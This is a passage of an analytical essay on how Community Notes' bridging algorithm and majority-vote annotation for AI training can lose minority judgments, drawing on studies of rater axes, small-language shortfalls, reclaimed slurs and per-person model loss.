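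The Collective Intelligence Project has also begun turning public input into tests for AI models. Agnew, its research director, describes evaluating a model against the organisation's Global Dialogues, which collect views on AI from around the world. Some of the first tests concern "digital twins", AI systems that simulate how members of a community would respond. Such a test doesn't need consensus, because it can compare the simulated answers with the full range of real people's answers. It could penalise a simulation for leaving out a view held by 6% of a community, as long as the sample was large enough to include those people and the evaluators did not first reduce each community to its average.

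## What does a bridging algorithm fail to see?

Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking system, uses past ratings to place every participant on a line, whereas Polis sorts people into groups. The Community Notes algorithm favours items that people towards both ends of the line approve of. Meta has adopted it for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, so it is now the main bridging method in everyday use. But a single line can represent only one kind of disagreement and does not capture other ways in which people differ.

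### How a note gets published

Contributors write short notes that correct a post or add context to it. Other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). In the early days of the system, which began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", so it could succeed by pleasing whichever side had sent more raters. In early 2022 the company, then called Twitter, replaced that rule with a bridging algorithm. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model behind it, which predicts the rating that rater u gives note n as

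r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u, the rater's intercept, measures how lenient the rater is compared with others. The factors f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on the line. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept, i_n, is the helpfulness left after the model accounts for leniency and viewpoint.

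The algorithm is not given anyone's politics. It estimates all the intercepts and factors together by minimizing squared prediction errors, with a penalty on large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on intercepts as on factors, so if shared viewpoint can explain the support for a note, the model mostly attributes it to viewpoint. To appear under the post, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and must pass further checks, including having a factor between −0.5 and 0.5.

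Suppose 80 raters in one camp have f_u = 1, 20 in the other have f_u = −1, all are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and μ is 0.2. If a note's average rating is a in the first camp and b in the second, then without the penalties the best fit is

i_n = (a + b)/2 − μ and f_n = (a − b)/2.

The number of raters in each camp has dropped out of the formula, so popularity no longer decides the result:

| Helpful in the camp of 80 | Helpful in the camp of 20 | Helpful overall | Intercept | Factor |
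|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0% | 100% | 20% | 0.30 | −0.50 |

Only the second note passes, although the first is more popular. Like Polis's group-aware consensus, this rule lets the smaller camp block notes but doesn't help it publish its own, even though the third note scores as well as the first.

A "helpful" rating can even count against a note. For a very lenient rater with i_u = 0.5, the model predicts a rating of 0.7 before accounting for the note, so "helpful" is only 0.3 higher than predicted. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, points out that a note has to average more than 0.3 above the predicted ratings to pass, so this rating can push a note that has just passed back below the threshold.

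### A second kind of disagreement

Wojcik and colleagues tried giving each rater and note a second factor. With only 3,261 raters, the second factor reduced the error on held-out ratings from 0.076 to 0.073, so they kept a single factor and expected to add more as the system grew. By mid-2026, more than a million people had rated enough notes for the model to place them, but X's algorithms still gave each of them one position.

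In September 2026, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, tested whether one position is enough. They refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters, this time with two factors each. An extra factor always improves the fit to the data used for fitting, so they also held back 2% of the ratings and measured how well models with different numbers of axes predicted them:

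| Axes in the model | Typical error on held-out ratings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3771 |
| 1 | 0.3085 |
| 2 | 0.2899 |
| 3 | 0.2892 |

The second axis improved the predictions about a quarter as much as the first did, and the third added almost nothing. These figures come from a smaller release of 55.7 million ratings, because X had replaced the original data before Andreou and Sirivianos could finish the comparison. On the original data, the second axis gave a similar gain, reducing the error from 0.2936 to 0.2784.

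The held-out test matters because a second axis can look important when it is only noise. When Andreou and Sirivianos randomly shuffled the ratings, the second axis still accounted for half the variation in the notes' positions, but it no longer improved predictions.

They interpret the first axis as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. On average, notes about COVID vaccines and the war in Ukraine lie furthest out on the second axis. Notes about immigration lie near its middle, although they divide raters more on the first axis than any other topic does. Active raters form two camps on the first axis but are spread continuously along the second, so an algorithm that sorted people into clusters might not find the second division.

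Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether the second axis merely reflects the subject of a note. They estimated raters' positions from notes on eight other topics, leaving out every note they had classed as being about COVID or Ukraine. They then fixed those positions, used half the ratings on the COVID and Ukraine notes to place those notes, and predicted the other half. For COVID notes, the error was 0.38 with no axes, 0.33 with the first axis and 0.27 with both. For Ukraine notes, it was 0.38, 0.35 and 0.28. So how people rate notes on other subjects helps predict which COVID and Ukraine notes they will find helpful, and for these two topics, adding the second axis reduced the error more than adding the first.

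This is strong evidence that raters disagree in at least two ways, but the evidence that the second is institutional trust is weaker. The second axis in the cross-topic test had a correlation of only 0.26 with the second axis in the main analysis and an equally strong one with the political axis, and nobody asked the raters whether they trusted institutions. Some of the second axis may be regional or linguistic, since the regional, national and language groups that X assigns to raters explain 7.1% of its variation, compared with 3.9% for the political axis.

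### Notes that cross the political divide and still fail

To find out what happens to notes that divide people only on the second axis, Andreou and Sirivianos took the fifth of notes that split raters least politically and sorted them by second-axis disagreement. Notes that scored high on it also attracted fewer ratings, so they repeated the comparison for notes with various minimum numbers of ratings:

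| Minimum ratings per note | Published, fifth with least second-axis disagreement | Published, fifth with most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 63.1% | 6.1% |
| 50 | 71.9% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 71.5% | 11.7% |

The gap remains large even for notes with at least 100 ratings, so a lack of ratings cannot explain most of it. The publication decisions are X's own, but the positions on the axes are estimates.

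Adding the second axis to X's model would not get these notes published under the present rule, because their intercepts are also low in the two-axis fit. In the group with the most second-axis disagreement, the average intercept was 0.58 with one axis and 0.56 with two, compared with about 0.80 in the group with the least. These numbers should not be compared with X's threshold of 0.40, because the refitted model uses a different scale.

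Some of this is arithmetic. Ratings can't go above 1, so a note that many of its raters reject can't have a high average, whatever they disagree about. Suppose there are 25 raters in each of four groups: left-wing and trusting, left-wing and distrustful, right-wing and trusting, and right-wing and distrustful. All the trusting raters call one note helpful and all the distrustful ones call it unhelpful. A second note is simply mediocre, and half of each group finds it helpful. With μ at 0.2 as before, the results are:

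| Note | Intercept | Political factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides people by trust | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mediocre | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

With one axis, the two notes are identical. The second axis records that half the raters found the first note very helpful, and which half, although it doesn't raise the note's score. As Andreou and Sirivianos say, whether a platform should act on that information is a design choice. Requiring agreement on both axes would be stricter than the present rule, and accepting agreement on either would be more permissive.

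The figures also don't show that the unpublished notes are good. The fifth of notes with the most disagreement on the second axis includes notes from both ends of that axis, so it could contain both sound corrections that distrustful people reject and unfounded attacks on official statistics that trusting people reject. Anyone who thinks X should publish more of these notes would need to specify which ones.

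### Too few people to bridge

A note can also fail because not enough people rate it. Laprevotte shows that the penalty on a note's intercept works like about nine extra ratings that contribute nothing. If a note has k ratings, and they are on average r̄ higher than the raters' leniency and viewpoints would predict, then

i_n = r̄ × k / (k + 9).

A note needs an average excess of 0.76 to reach 0.40 with ten ratings, 0.58 with 20 and 0.44 with 100. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had failed only this test. A third of them had a high enough average but too few ratings. Many of these will never get enough. Among those at least 180 days old, 44% had received no ratings from established raters after their first day.

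Small language communities are especially exposed to this problem. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, notes in Greek script have a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. X published 7.8% of the Greek notes and 10.9% of notes overall. When Andreou and Sirivianos reweighted the Greek notes to match the overall distribution of ratings per note, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the overall rate. They did the same for nine other language communities, identified roughly by script and accents, and only Hindi remained below average, at 9.3%.

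The shortfall seems to come mostly from the number of ratings and not from how the algorithm treats these languages, but the reweighting isn't conclusive. Publication itself attracts ratings, so the heavily rated notes may be a favourable selection. Greek notes did worse than the overall rate at every level below 100 ratings and better above it, so the adjusted figure depends heavily on a few hundred notes.

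Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, looked at smaller communities still. Contributors wrote 671,358 notes between September 2024 and June 2025, in 79 languages, but more than 90% were in English, Spanish, Japanese, Portuguese or French. For 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, not one note reached "helpful". X has separate models that are meant to make publication easier in newer regions and smaller languages, but these seem to stop helping below roughly that level. (Software identified the languages, and its errors matter most for the rarest ones.)

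These speakers lose their influence before aggregation, much like the respondents from small countries who were dropped from the Moral Machine models. Neither a second axis nor a fairer formula for combining ratings would help them, because the ratings are missing. Andreou and Sirivianos recommend recruiting more raters in these languages and, where there are still too few, using fact-checking that does not depend on bridging. They advise against lowering the threshold, because a coordinated group is easiest to assemble in a small community.

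### Publishing by precedent

For notes that have some ratings but not enough, Laprevotte proposes publishing by precedent. The rule leaves out the note's intercept and summarises the ratings with eight numbers, four for each political camp: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters far from the centre. It publishes a note that does at least as well on all eight as five notes X has already published. The note must also pass three safeguards: no rejected note has done at least as well as it on all eight, its total support reaches a minimum, and it would still qualify after one more strongly negative rating from either camp.

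Laprevotte replayed the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. It would have published 75% of the notes that X published, plus 35,945 others. For notes that both X and the rule selected, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours. X sometimes shows notes to randomly chosen users, whose ratings are a check on quality because they did not choose what to rate. These users rated the additional notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X selected and 92.0% for notes that both selected.

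This is good evidence that the current system withholds many notes that ordinary users would welcome. However, the rule still uses a single political axis. In the example with four groups, the note that divided people by trust had strong opposition in both political camps, so it would rarely match five published notes on all eight numbers. Publishing by precedent makes it easier to publish notes with few ratings, but it does little for notes that divide people in a way the axis does not represent.

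### The influence of very active raters

The positions on the line also depend on who does the rating. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that about 20% of contributors supply 80% of the ratings, and that the most active tenth are more divided by party than the rest. When Nudo and colleagues deleted the ratings of the ten most active people, out of about 1.3 million, and reran X's published code, 4,587 of the 152,565 published notes (3%) lost their published status.

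Three per cent is a lot of influence for ten people. Some of it may not come from their opinions, because deleting their ratings leaves many notes with fewer ratings, and that alone lowers an intercept. Deleting the same number of ratings at random from the same notes would show how much of the effect comes from having fewer ratings.

Bridging gives either camp something close to a veto, and a small organised group can exploit that. Laprevotte cites 2025 simulations by Truong and colleagues in which 5–20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes they targeted. In Laprevotte's own tests, adding the precedent rule to X's system cut the share of targeted notes that one established account could suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%, but raised the share that five accounts could promote from 4.0% to 17.7%. A rule that is more open to notes with little support will generally make it easier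 for a few accounts to promote notes, which matters for any attempt to give small groups more influence.

### Less polarised, or more cautious?

Supporters of bridging hope that it changes how people rate as well as which notes appear. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared ratings before and after the switch from majority voting in February 2022, using 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. Raters' estimated positions became less sharply divided into two camps, including among contributors active in both periods. An index of how neatly contributors' ratings of one another split them into two opposing blocs fell from 0.74 to 0.65. The share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%, so people disagreed more often but less along party lines.

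Bertani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the algorithm caused the change, because the pool of contributors was growing and the platform was changing in other ways. In 2026, Andreou and Sirivianos still found two political camps among people who had rated 50 or more notes.

Polarisation may also fall because people in the minority stop saying what they think. In September 2022, X began to score contributors on whether their ratings matched the eventual verdict on each note, and required new contributors to reach a minimum score before they could write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing the Auditors* that raters on the minority side then moved towards the majority. The minority's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and its average distance from the centre fell from 0.52 to 0.41. The proportion of its ratings that went to controversial notes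 also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

The estimates of distance are imprecise, and X relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time, so this evidence is only suggestive. It also can't explain most of what Bertani and colleagues observed, because their data end in September 2022. But the algorithm that Wojcik and colleagues describe already created a milder version of the same incentive. It discarded all ratings from anyone who matched the provisional verdict less than 66% of the time. This filter and a similar one for authors removed about half of all raters. Someone who regularly notices problems that others miss could be excluded for this, and would then have no influence even on notes where everyone agrees.

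Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by how predictable their ratings are, given their viewpoint, instead of by how often they agree with the result. A consistent dissenter would keep full influence. On later data, the method reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%. But it would not reward someone whose unusual ratings reflect knowledge of a single subject, because the model would treat those ratings as erratic.

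### One-sided claims and knowledge that few people have

One objection is that bridging exists to withhold one-sided content, so it makes little sense to count withheld notes as losses. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) argue for such algorithms in *Bridging Systems*. Most social media feeds favour whatever attracts clicks and replies, which rewards people for being divisive. Bridging is meant to reward content that increases understanding and trust between opponents. They stress that the aim is to make conflict more constructive, not to remove disagreement.

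Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, have some evidence that this produces better notes. In a survey experiment, people who saw a note chosen by a bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old 84% rule. Republicans rated the bridging notes about ten percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by the baseline methods, and Democrats about three points. The 41% is probably an overestimate, because the same survey helped the team choose the algorithm. In a later survey, which used a lower threshold for including notes, the reduction was 26%.

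The objection is right about notes that divide people politically. Andreou and Sirivianos found that only 0.45% of notes that divide raters by party but not along the second axis get published, as the designers intended. Someone could reasonably extend the argument to the second axis and say that a note only people who trust institutions find helpful is also one-sided. Pooling would not necessarily get such notes published, since a note that half its raters reject would also have failed the old 84% rule.

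The argument is much weaker for a note that is true, or that protects someone, but that only a few people are in a position to recognise. Suppose a post recommends a malaria drug, and a note warns that it can destroy the red blood cells of people with an inherited enzyme deficiency. Patients and some doctors know this is true, but most raters don't. Compare it with a partisan claim that has equally few supporters, all from one camp. Each note has ten supporters out of 100 raters, 50 from each camp. With μ at 0.2 and the penalties included, the intercepts are roughly:

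| Note | If the other 90 rate it unhelpful | If the other 90 don't rate it |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan claim, ten supporters in one camp | −0.09 | 0.12 |
| Medical warning, five supporters in each camp | −0.09 | 0.42 |

If people who can't judge the warning reject it anyway, it gets the same score as the partisan claim. If they don't vote on it, the algorithm distinguishes the two very well, because the warning's ten supporters come from both sides, and the warning just passes the threshold. So a bridging algorithm can detect knowledge that few people have, as long as those people are politically mixed and everyone else doesn't vote.

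The first condition fails when a harm falls mainly on people who share a political outlook, as many ethnic and religious minorities largely do in some countries. Their accurate warning produces the same ratings as a partisan claim, and gets 0.12 even if everyone else abstains. To distinguish the two, a method would need information beyond the ratings, such as evidence that the warning is true or that its supporters are the people affected.

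We do not know how often this happens. Stewart and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation went unpublished. This shows that accuracy is not enough for publication, but elections divide the parties, so those notes may have been easy to verify but unwelcome to one side. The findings of Alimohammadi and colleagues are more relevant because they suggest that people in the minority withdraw from the subjects where they disagree most. However, the researchers defined the minority by its position on the line and did not check whether its members were right.

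Laprevotte's quality check can't fill the gap either. Ratings from randomly chosen users are a fair test of whether a note is broadly helpful, but most of these users would be no better than the original raters at recognising a warning that only patients and specialists understand. None of these studies asked people with the relevant knowledge or experience to judge the notes that X left unpublished.

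## Which reports of harm disappear when those exposed are few?

A medical warning can fail on Community Notes because most raters can't tell that it is true. Reports of harm from AI systems face the same problem, unlike matters of taste. If 5% of people like short answers and 95% like long ones, both groups are right about what they like. But if only 5% of people know that an innocent-looking word is a slur, the other 95% are mistaken when they call it harmless.

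Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Someone who gets a longer answer than they wanted loses a few seconds. Missing a threat, or repeating a slur to the people it insults, can do much more damage than a mistaken warning usually does. A majority vote counts "harmless" from someone who has never encountered the word as a vote against the person who has, and it treats a missed harm and a false alarm as equally bad.

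### Five raters and a slur that few people know

Suppose 5% of raters recognise a slur, and five raters drawn at random judge each item. The chance that none of the five recognises it is 0.95⁵, so about 77% of the items that contain it get no report at all. In another 20%, one rater objects and the other four outvote them. A majority needs at least three raters who know the word, which happens with probability

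10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.0012,

or about once in 860 items. Hiring more raters doesn't rescue the vote. With 59 per item, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them knows the word, but a majority would need 30.

The developer could instead act on any single report, but raters also make mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 items contain the slur, and that raters who see nothing wrong with an item still flag it 2% of the time:

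| Rule | Slurs caught, of 100 | Harmless items flagged, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five random raters | 0.3 | 1 |
| Any flag from five random raters | 30 | 951 |
| One rater who knows the word | 100 | 198 |

Acting whenever any rater flags an item catches 30 slurs but also raises about 950 false alarms. This rule beats the majority vote only if missing a slur is at least 32 times as bad as flagging a harmless item. One rater who knows the word catches far more slurs, with about a fifth of the false alarms and a fifth of the labour.

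Learned clusters are unlikely to isolate that rater. In a pool of 100 people who each judge 20 items, the five who know the word would together judge about one item containing it, and no algorithm can form a cluster from one judgment. Grouping raters by demographic might work better if the developer recorded the right attribute and most people in the group know the word.

### Asking the people a text targets

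Members of the group that a text may demean are often a small part of the annotator pool, so in *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) made an early attempt to predict these members' responses automatically. The researchers argue for listening to these people because they would bear the harm and probably have the most relevant experience of it.

Their system uses one language model to identify the group a text targets and another to predict how offensive a particular annotator would find the text, from 0 to 4. The second model uses the annotator's demographic details and answers to a short survey about life online. Together, the models estimate how members of the targeted group would rate the text. The average error in predicting the group's mean rating was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model given only the text.

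That is a useful gain, but the test included only texts that at least one member of the targeted group had rated. In the slur example, 77% of items would have no such rating, so nobody could check the predictions for them. The system also has to identify the right group. On 100 texts that the researchers checked by hand, its answer was fully correct for 58% and at least partly correct for 81%. Its predictions were especially poor for some annotators, including transgender people, for whom the average error was above 1.24. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using the predictions to decide which texts need more human judgments, not as a substitute for recruiting people from the groups concerned.

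Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, did recruit them. They collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts mentioning one of eight groups, such as Muslims, women or Black people. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post. The two sides reached different verdicts on 27.5% of posts. The researchers then trained the same language model on three versions of the labels and tested it against the verdicts of group members:

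| Labels used for training | Accuracy on 669 test posts |
|---|---|
| Outsiders only | 72.3% |
| Majority of both sides together | 74.9% |
| Group members only | 75.2% |

Suvarna and colleagues conclude that combining the labels dilutes the group's judgment, but the difference is only 0.3 percentage points, or two posts out of 669. Most of the improvement over outsiders' labels came from having group members in the pool at all. When group members supply half the ratings, they are hard to outvote. A random sample of the public would contain far fewer members of most of these groups.

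Outsiders may also notice a harm but underrate it. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), disabled people gave ableist comments an average toxicity score of 7.07, while non-disabled people gave them 6.01. Both groups gave other comments about 2.5. If disabled people made up 5% of a pool, their ratings would raise the average for ableist comments from 6.01 to only 6.06. The study's three toxicity classifiers, which are automated text-screening tools, averaged between 3.3 and 4.0. They did especially badly on comments that sounded kind or contained no insulting words.

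### Where offensive ends and hateful begins

Many datasets have too few ratings per item to tell a minority's view from random error. HateXplain, a widely used collection of 20,148 social media posts, has three ratings per post. Each annotator labeled a post hateful, offensive or normal, and developers usually train on the majority label.

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that those annotators disagreed on about half the posts. In the test set, 42.6% of the disagreements were between "hateful" and "offensive" alone, with nobody choosing "normal". Annotators disagreed most often on posts with the majority label "offensive" (68%, compared with 51% for "hateful" and 36% for "normal").

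Some of this pattern would appear on any three-step scale, because the middle label has a neighbour on each side. If every split were between two labels and the three possible pairs were equally common, each pair would account for a third of the splits, so 42.6% is a moderate concentration. The words annotators highlighted to justify their labels are better evidence that they held different standards. Among pairs of annotators who disagreed at this boundary, 58% highlighted sets of words that overlapped by more than half, and some highlighted exactly the same words. These annotators had apparently read the post in the same way but applied different standards to it.

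A model trained on majority labels was right about 80% of the time when annotators had agreed and 58% when they had not. Training on the proportions of votes didn't close the gap, and training a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaging the outputs widened it to 28 points. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that fixes made after annotation come too late. I think the accuracy figures only weakly support this, because they appear to count the majority label as correct. A model whose answer matched the outvoted annotator's would therefore be scored as wrong. On a post that split two to one, even one of the three original annotators, chosen at random, would match the majority only 67% of the time.

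When the majority-label model was wrong about a boundary post, its average confidence was 71%, compared with 50% for the per-annotator version. This matters for harm because a moderation team that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would probably never see many of the majority-label model's errors.

Having only three annotators per post is a serious limitation, as the researchers acknowledge. If every annotator picked the wrong one of two labels 10% of the time, 27% of posts would show a split even though everyone held the same view. HateXplain also doesn't record who the annotators were. The outvoted person may have belonged to the group under attack or may have misread the post, so the study can't establish that majority voting discarded anyone's values in particular.

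### What changed when a model learned from every rating

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how the treatment of disagreement changes a trained chatbot. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who gave 27,375 ratings of answers to prompts about gender. On average, about three people rated each of 1,761 answers on five-point scales for toxicity and four other qualities. The researchers then trained seven open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters on these ratings, using direct preference optimization (DPO). GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1.

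| Treatment of the ratings | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement contains information about safety. But averaging also removes the disagreement, and it did almost as well. So majority voting may lose mostly the strength of people's ratings. Three raters using a five-point scale can easily choose three different points, and the researchers' version of majority voting then picks one at random. That would explain why it did little better than keeping a single rater's answer. Keeping every rating also gave the models about three times as many ratings to learn from.

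In another experiment, they trained models on ratings from one social group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were slightly higher for models trained on ratings from liberal rather than conservative participants, and from White rather than Black participants. These differences are small but statistically significant, so the choice of raters affects the finished model. It is harder to justify calling one of these models better, because GPT-4o-mini did the scoring and its scores may reflect one group's standards.

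None of this tests clustering, because nobody sorted raters by their judgments. The experiment on social groups also had no pooled model for comparison, and a lower average toxicity doesn't show whether the models avoid a harm that only a few raters reported. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) does test clusters, on language tasks where annotators often disagree. Models of annotators grouped by agreement outperformed both majority voting and a separate model for each annotator. This is encouraging for clustering in general, but performance across a whole dataset could improve even if the 5% who know a slur were grouped with people who don't.

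### Three reasons to listen to an annotator

Whether a small group's report should prevail depends on why the developer asked for judgments. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the philosopher Steve Coyne distinguishes three reasons that developers often mix up.

Annotators may be applying the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to look at. A report of harm then counts only if the designers would agree with it. Coyne's example is OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, which used agreement with its researchers to select annotators, with a soft threshold of 75%. Under such a rule, someone who recognises a slur that the researchers don't know looks like a poor annotator. But if the designers want to track real harm, they have a reason to choose people who can detect it.

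Annotators may instead be supplying evidence about a fact. The case for letting a few people prevail is strongest here, because what matters is how much each person knows. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular social position can often see things that outsiders miss, and concludes that a pool needs a wide range of people more than it needs the population's exact proportions. He also says that a yes-or-no majority may be defensible for facts, citing the kind of reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. In the slur example, each voter has only a 5% chance of being right, so adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

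The fact in question can also be what a community thinks. Coyne treats offensiveness this way, and recommends recording the share of people who object instead of a verdict. If 5% of the public objected to a word, the record would show 5%, which is better than zero but unlikely to change what a model does. If the developer asked only the people the word insults, the figure might be 90%. Much of the dispute about minority reports is about which community's standards apply, and calling offensiveness a community standard doesn't settle that.

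In Coyne's remaining model, annotators have authority. They act as a small legislature, and because they represent the public, their decision binds the developer whether or not it is correct. Majority rule is the usual starting point, so a small group's report would normally lose. But people accept losing a vote partly because they can expect to win others. A group that loses every vote about insults to itself can't expect this, which is a good argument for giving it extra weight or a protected right.

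Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and choosing a model for each. For the slur, I would ask people who know the word whether it is an insult and how people use it, and accept their answer even if any number of people who have never heard it disagree. Whether a chatbot should refuse to repeat the word is a different question that affects novelists, historians and the insulted group, so knowing what the word means doesn't give anyone the sole right to decide.

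### When the strictest reader decides

A developer who follows whichever group objects most, to avoid missing harm, can silence the people this is meant to protect. Many marginalised communities have reclaimed slurs and use them among themselves with affection or pride. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators about posts containing slurs for their own communities, 100 posts for each of three slurs. They compared the answers with scores from Perspective API, a Google service that rates how abusive a text is.

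For the slur against Black people, the average gap between the service's score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported was 0.14 when annotators imagined that the author was not Black, and 0.42 when they imagined that the author was Black. No post containing the word scored below 0.40. In effect, the service treated Black users who wrote the word as outsiders attacking Black people.

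The annotators also disagreed among themselves. When they imagined an author from their own community, their agreement about reporting posts was between 0.17 and 0.20 for the three words, where 0 is the level expected at random and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample is tiny, and Chance and colleagues recruited it through organisations for AI researchers, so we can't infer from it what these communities think. But the disagreement makes it hard to defend treating any one member as their spokesperson. If six members each independently object to 20% of harmless posts, a rule that removes a post when any of them objects would remove 74% of those posts. Requiring at least four objections would remove under 2%.

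The strictest readers are often outsiders to the group a post is about. Suvarna and colleagues distinguish "missed harm", where outsiders overlook something that group members call toxic, from "amplified harm", where outsiders object to something that group members consider benign. Amplified harm was more common overall, particularly in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people, but missed harm was more common in posts about Asian people. Following group members' judgments would therefore lift some restrictions and add others, while following the strictest group can only add restrictions.

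Automated systems also make both kinds of mistake. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, one comment explained that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people gave the comment an average ableism score of 1.33, while two language models of the time gave it 6.0 and 6.6. A filter built on the models' scores could have removed a disabled person's objection to the word along with the insult.

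Groups may also report speech that only criticizes them. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) describes an experiment with supporters and opponents of vaccination. Participants flagged 55.3% of abuse aimed at their own side and 49.4% of abuse aimed at the other. They also flagged 2.8% of non-abusive criticism of their own side and 0.4% of such criticism of the other. Even a 2.8% rate can produce many reports, because criticism is much more common than abuse in many discussions. If 950 of 1,000 comments about a group were critical and 50 were abusive, its members would flag about 27 critical comments and 28 abusive ones, so a platform that removed everything they flagged would delete about as much criticism as abuse.

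Having a second informed rater check flagged items removes many of these errors. In the slur example, one informed rater mistakenly flagged 198 harmless items. If a second checked everything the first had flagged, and made mistakes independently at the same 2% rate, only about four harmless items would remain flagged. The check would take only 298 extra ratings for 10,000 items. It would help much less with reclaimed slurs, because two members of a community may disagree about them for good reasons, and a third opinion would not settle the matter.

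The work would also fall on a small number of people. With five random raters per item, the 5% who know the slur together supply an average of one rating for every four items. If one of them had to see every item, each would rate four times as many, including insults aimed at them. Muhumuza and colleagues therefore call for fair pay, voluntary participation, clear warnings and mental-health support. A system like Fleisig and colleagues' could reduce the load by sending people only the texts that seem to concern them, but if it failed to recognise a text's target, that text would again reach nobody who could see the harm.

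## How do you measure what a grouping cost the people in it?

A developer can measure what people lost through a grouping by training models with and without it and comparing how well each predicts the same people's judgments. This works only if the data record who made each judgment. Overall accuracy can rise even when predictions get worse for some people, so it can't replace this comparison.

### The same people under three models

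The developer holds out some of each person's judgments, perhaps a fifth, and uses the rest to train one pooled model, a model for each group and a model for each person. If a_i is the share of person i's held-out judgments that a model predicts correctly, then

loss compared with pooling = a_i(pooled) − a_i(grouped)

loss compared with individual modelling = a_i(individual) − a_i(grouped).

A negative loss means the person gained from the grouping. The developer has to form the groups from the training judgments alone, because people seem to fit a cluster better on the choices used to assign them to it. Each person should also get the model that the system would give them, even if another model predicts their judgments better.

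Measuring what people lose by being grouped requires comparing the same people under the pooled model and under their cluster's model. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, a 2026 study of 21 workers, gives an accuracy of 52.1% for a pooled model and 53.2% and 52.7% for the models of two clusters. It doesn't give the pooled model's accuracy for each cluster separately, so one of the clusters may have done better under pooling.

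Controls help show where a gain comes from. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026), which tested a training method on film recommendations, compared ten learned clusters with ten random ones. If the random clusters had done as well, the gain could not have come from grouping similar people. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tested how well language models predict a person's judgments of how helpful answers are. The models were right 52.5% of the time after seeing eight of that person's other judgments, and 48.3% of the time in a control that used examples from other people, so only about four points came from knowing the individual.

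In the same study, the majority label of three annotators matched each annotator's own helpfulness label 76.7% of the time. This figure is inflated, and makes individual modelling look hopeless, because the majority label includes the vote it is supposed to predict. Whenever two of the three annotators agree, the majority automatically matches at least two-thirds of the votes. A fair test would leave each person's own vote out of the majority label used to predict it.

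*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) reports a larger comparison on 1,394 participants in PRISM, the international dataset of chatbot ratings. A shared reward model scored each answer, and a straight line converted the score into a predicted rating from 0 to 100. The typical error on held-out ratings was 25.5 points with one line for everybody and 23.7 with a separate line for each person. It fell to 23.3 with a compromise that stays closer to the common line for people with few ratings, but the compromise helped 71.9% of people and hurt 28.1%. When Raj used the compromise to predict choices between answers, a standard measure of fit improved by 5.7% on average, but the median change was close to zero and most of the benefit went to a minority with unusual baselines.

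Separate lines needed about 20 ratings per person just to match the common line. With less data, individual models are a poor benchmark, and a grouping can seem harmless because they are so badly trained. One way to check is to collect many more judgments from a random subset of people and see whether their individual models outperform the grouped ones.

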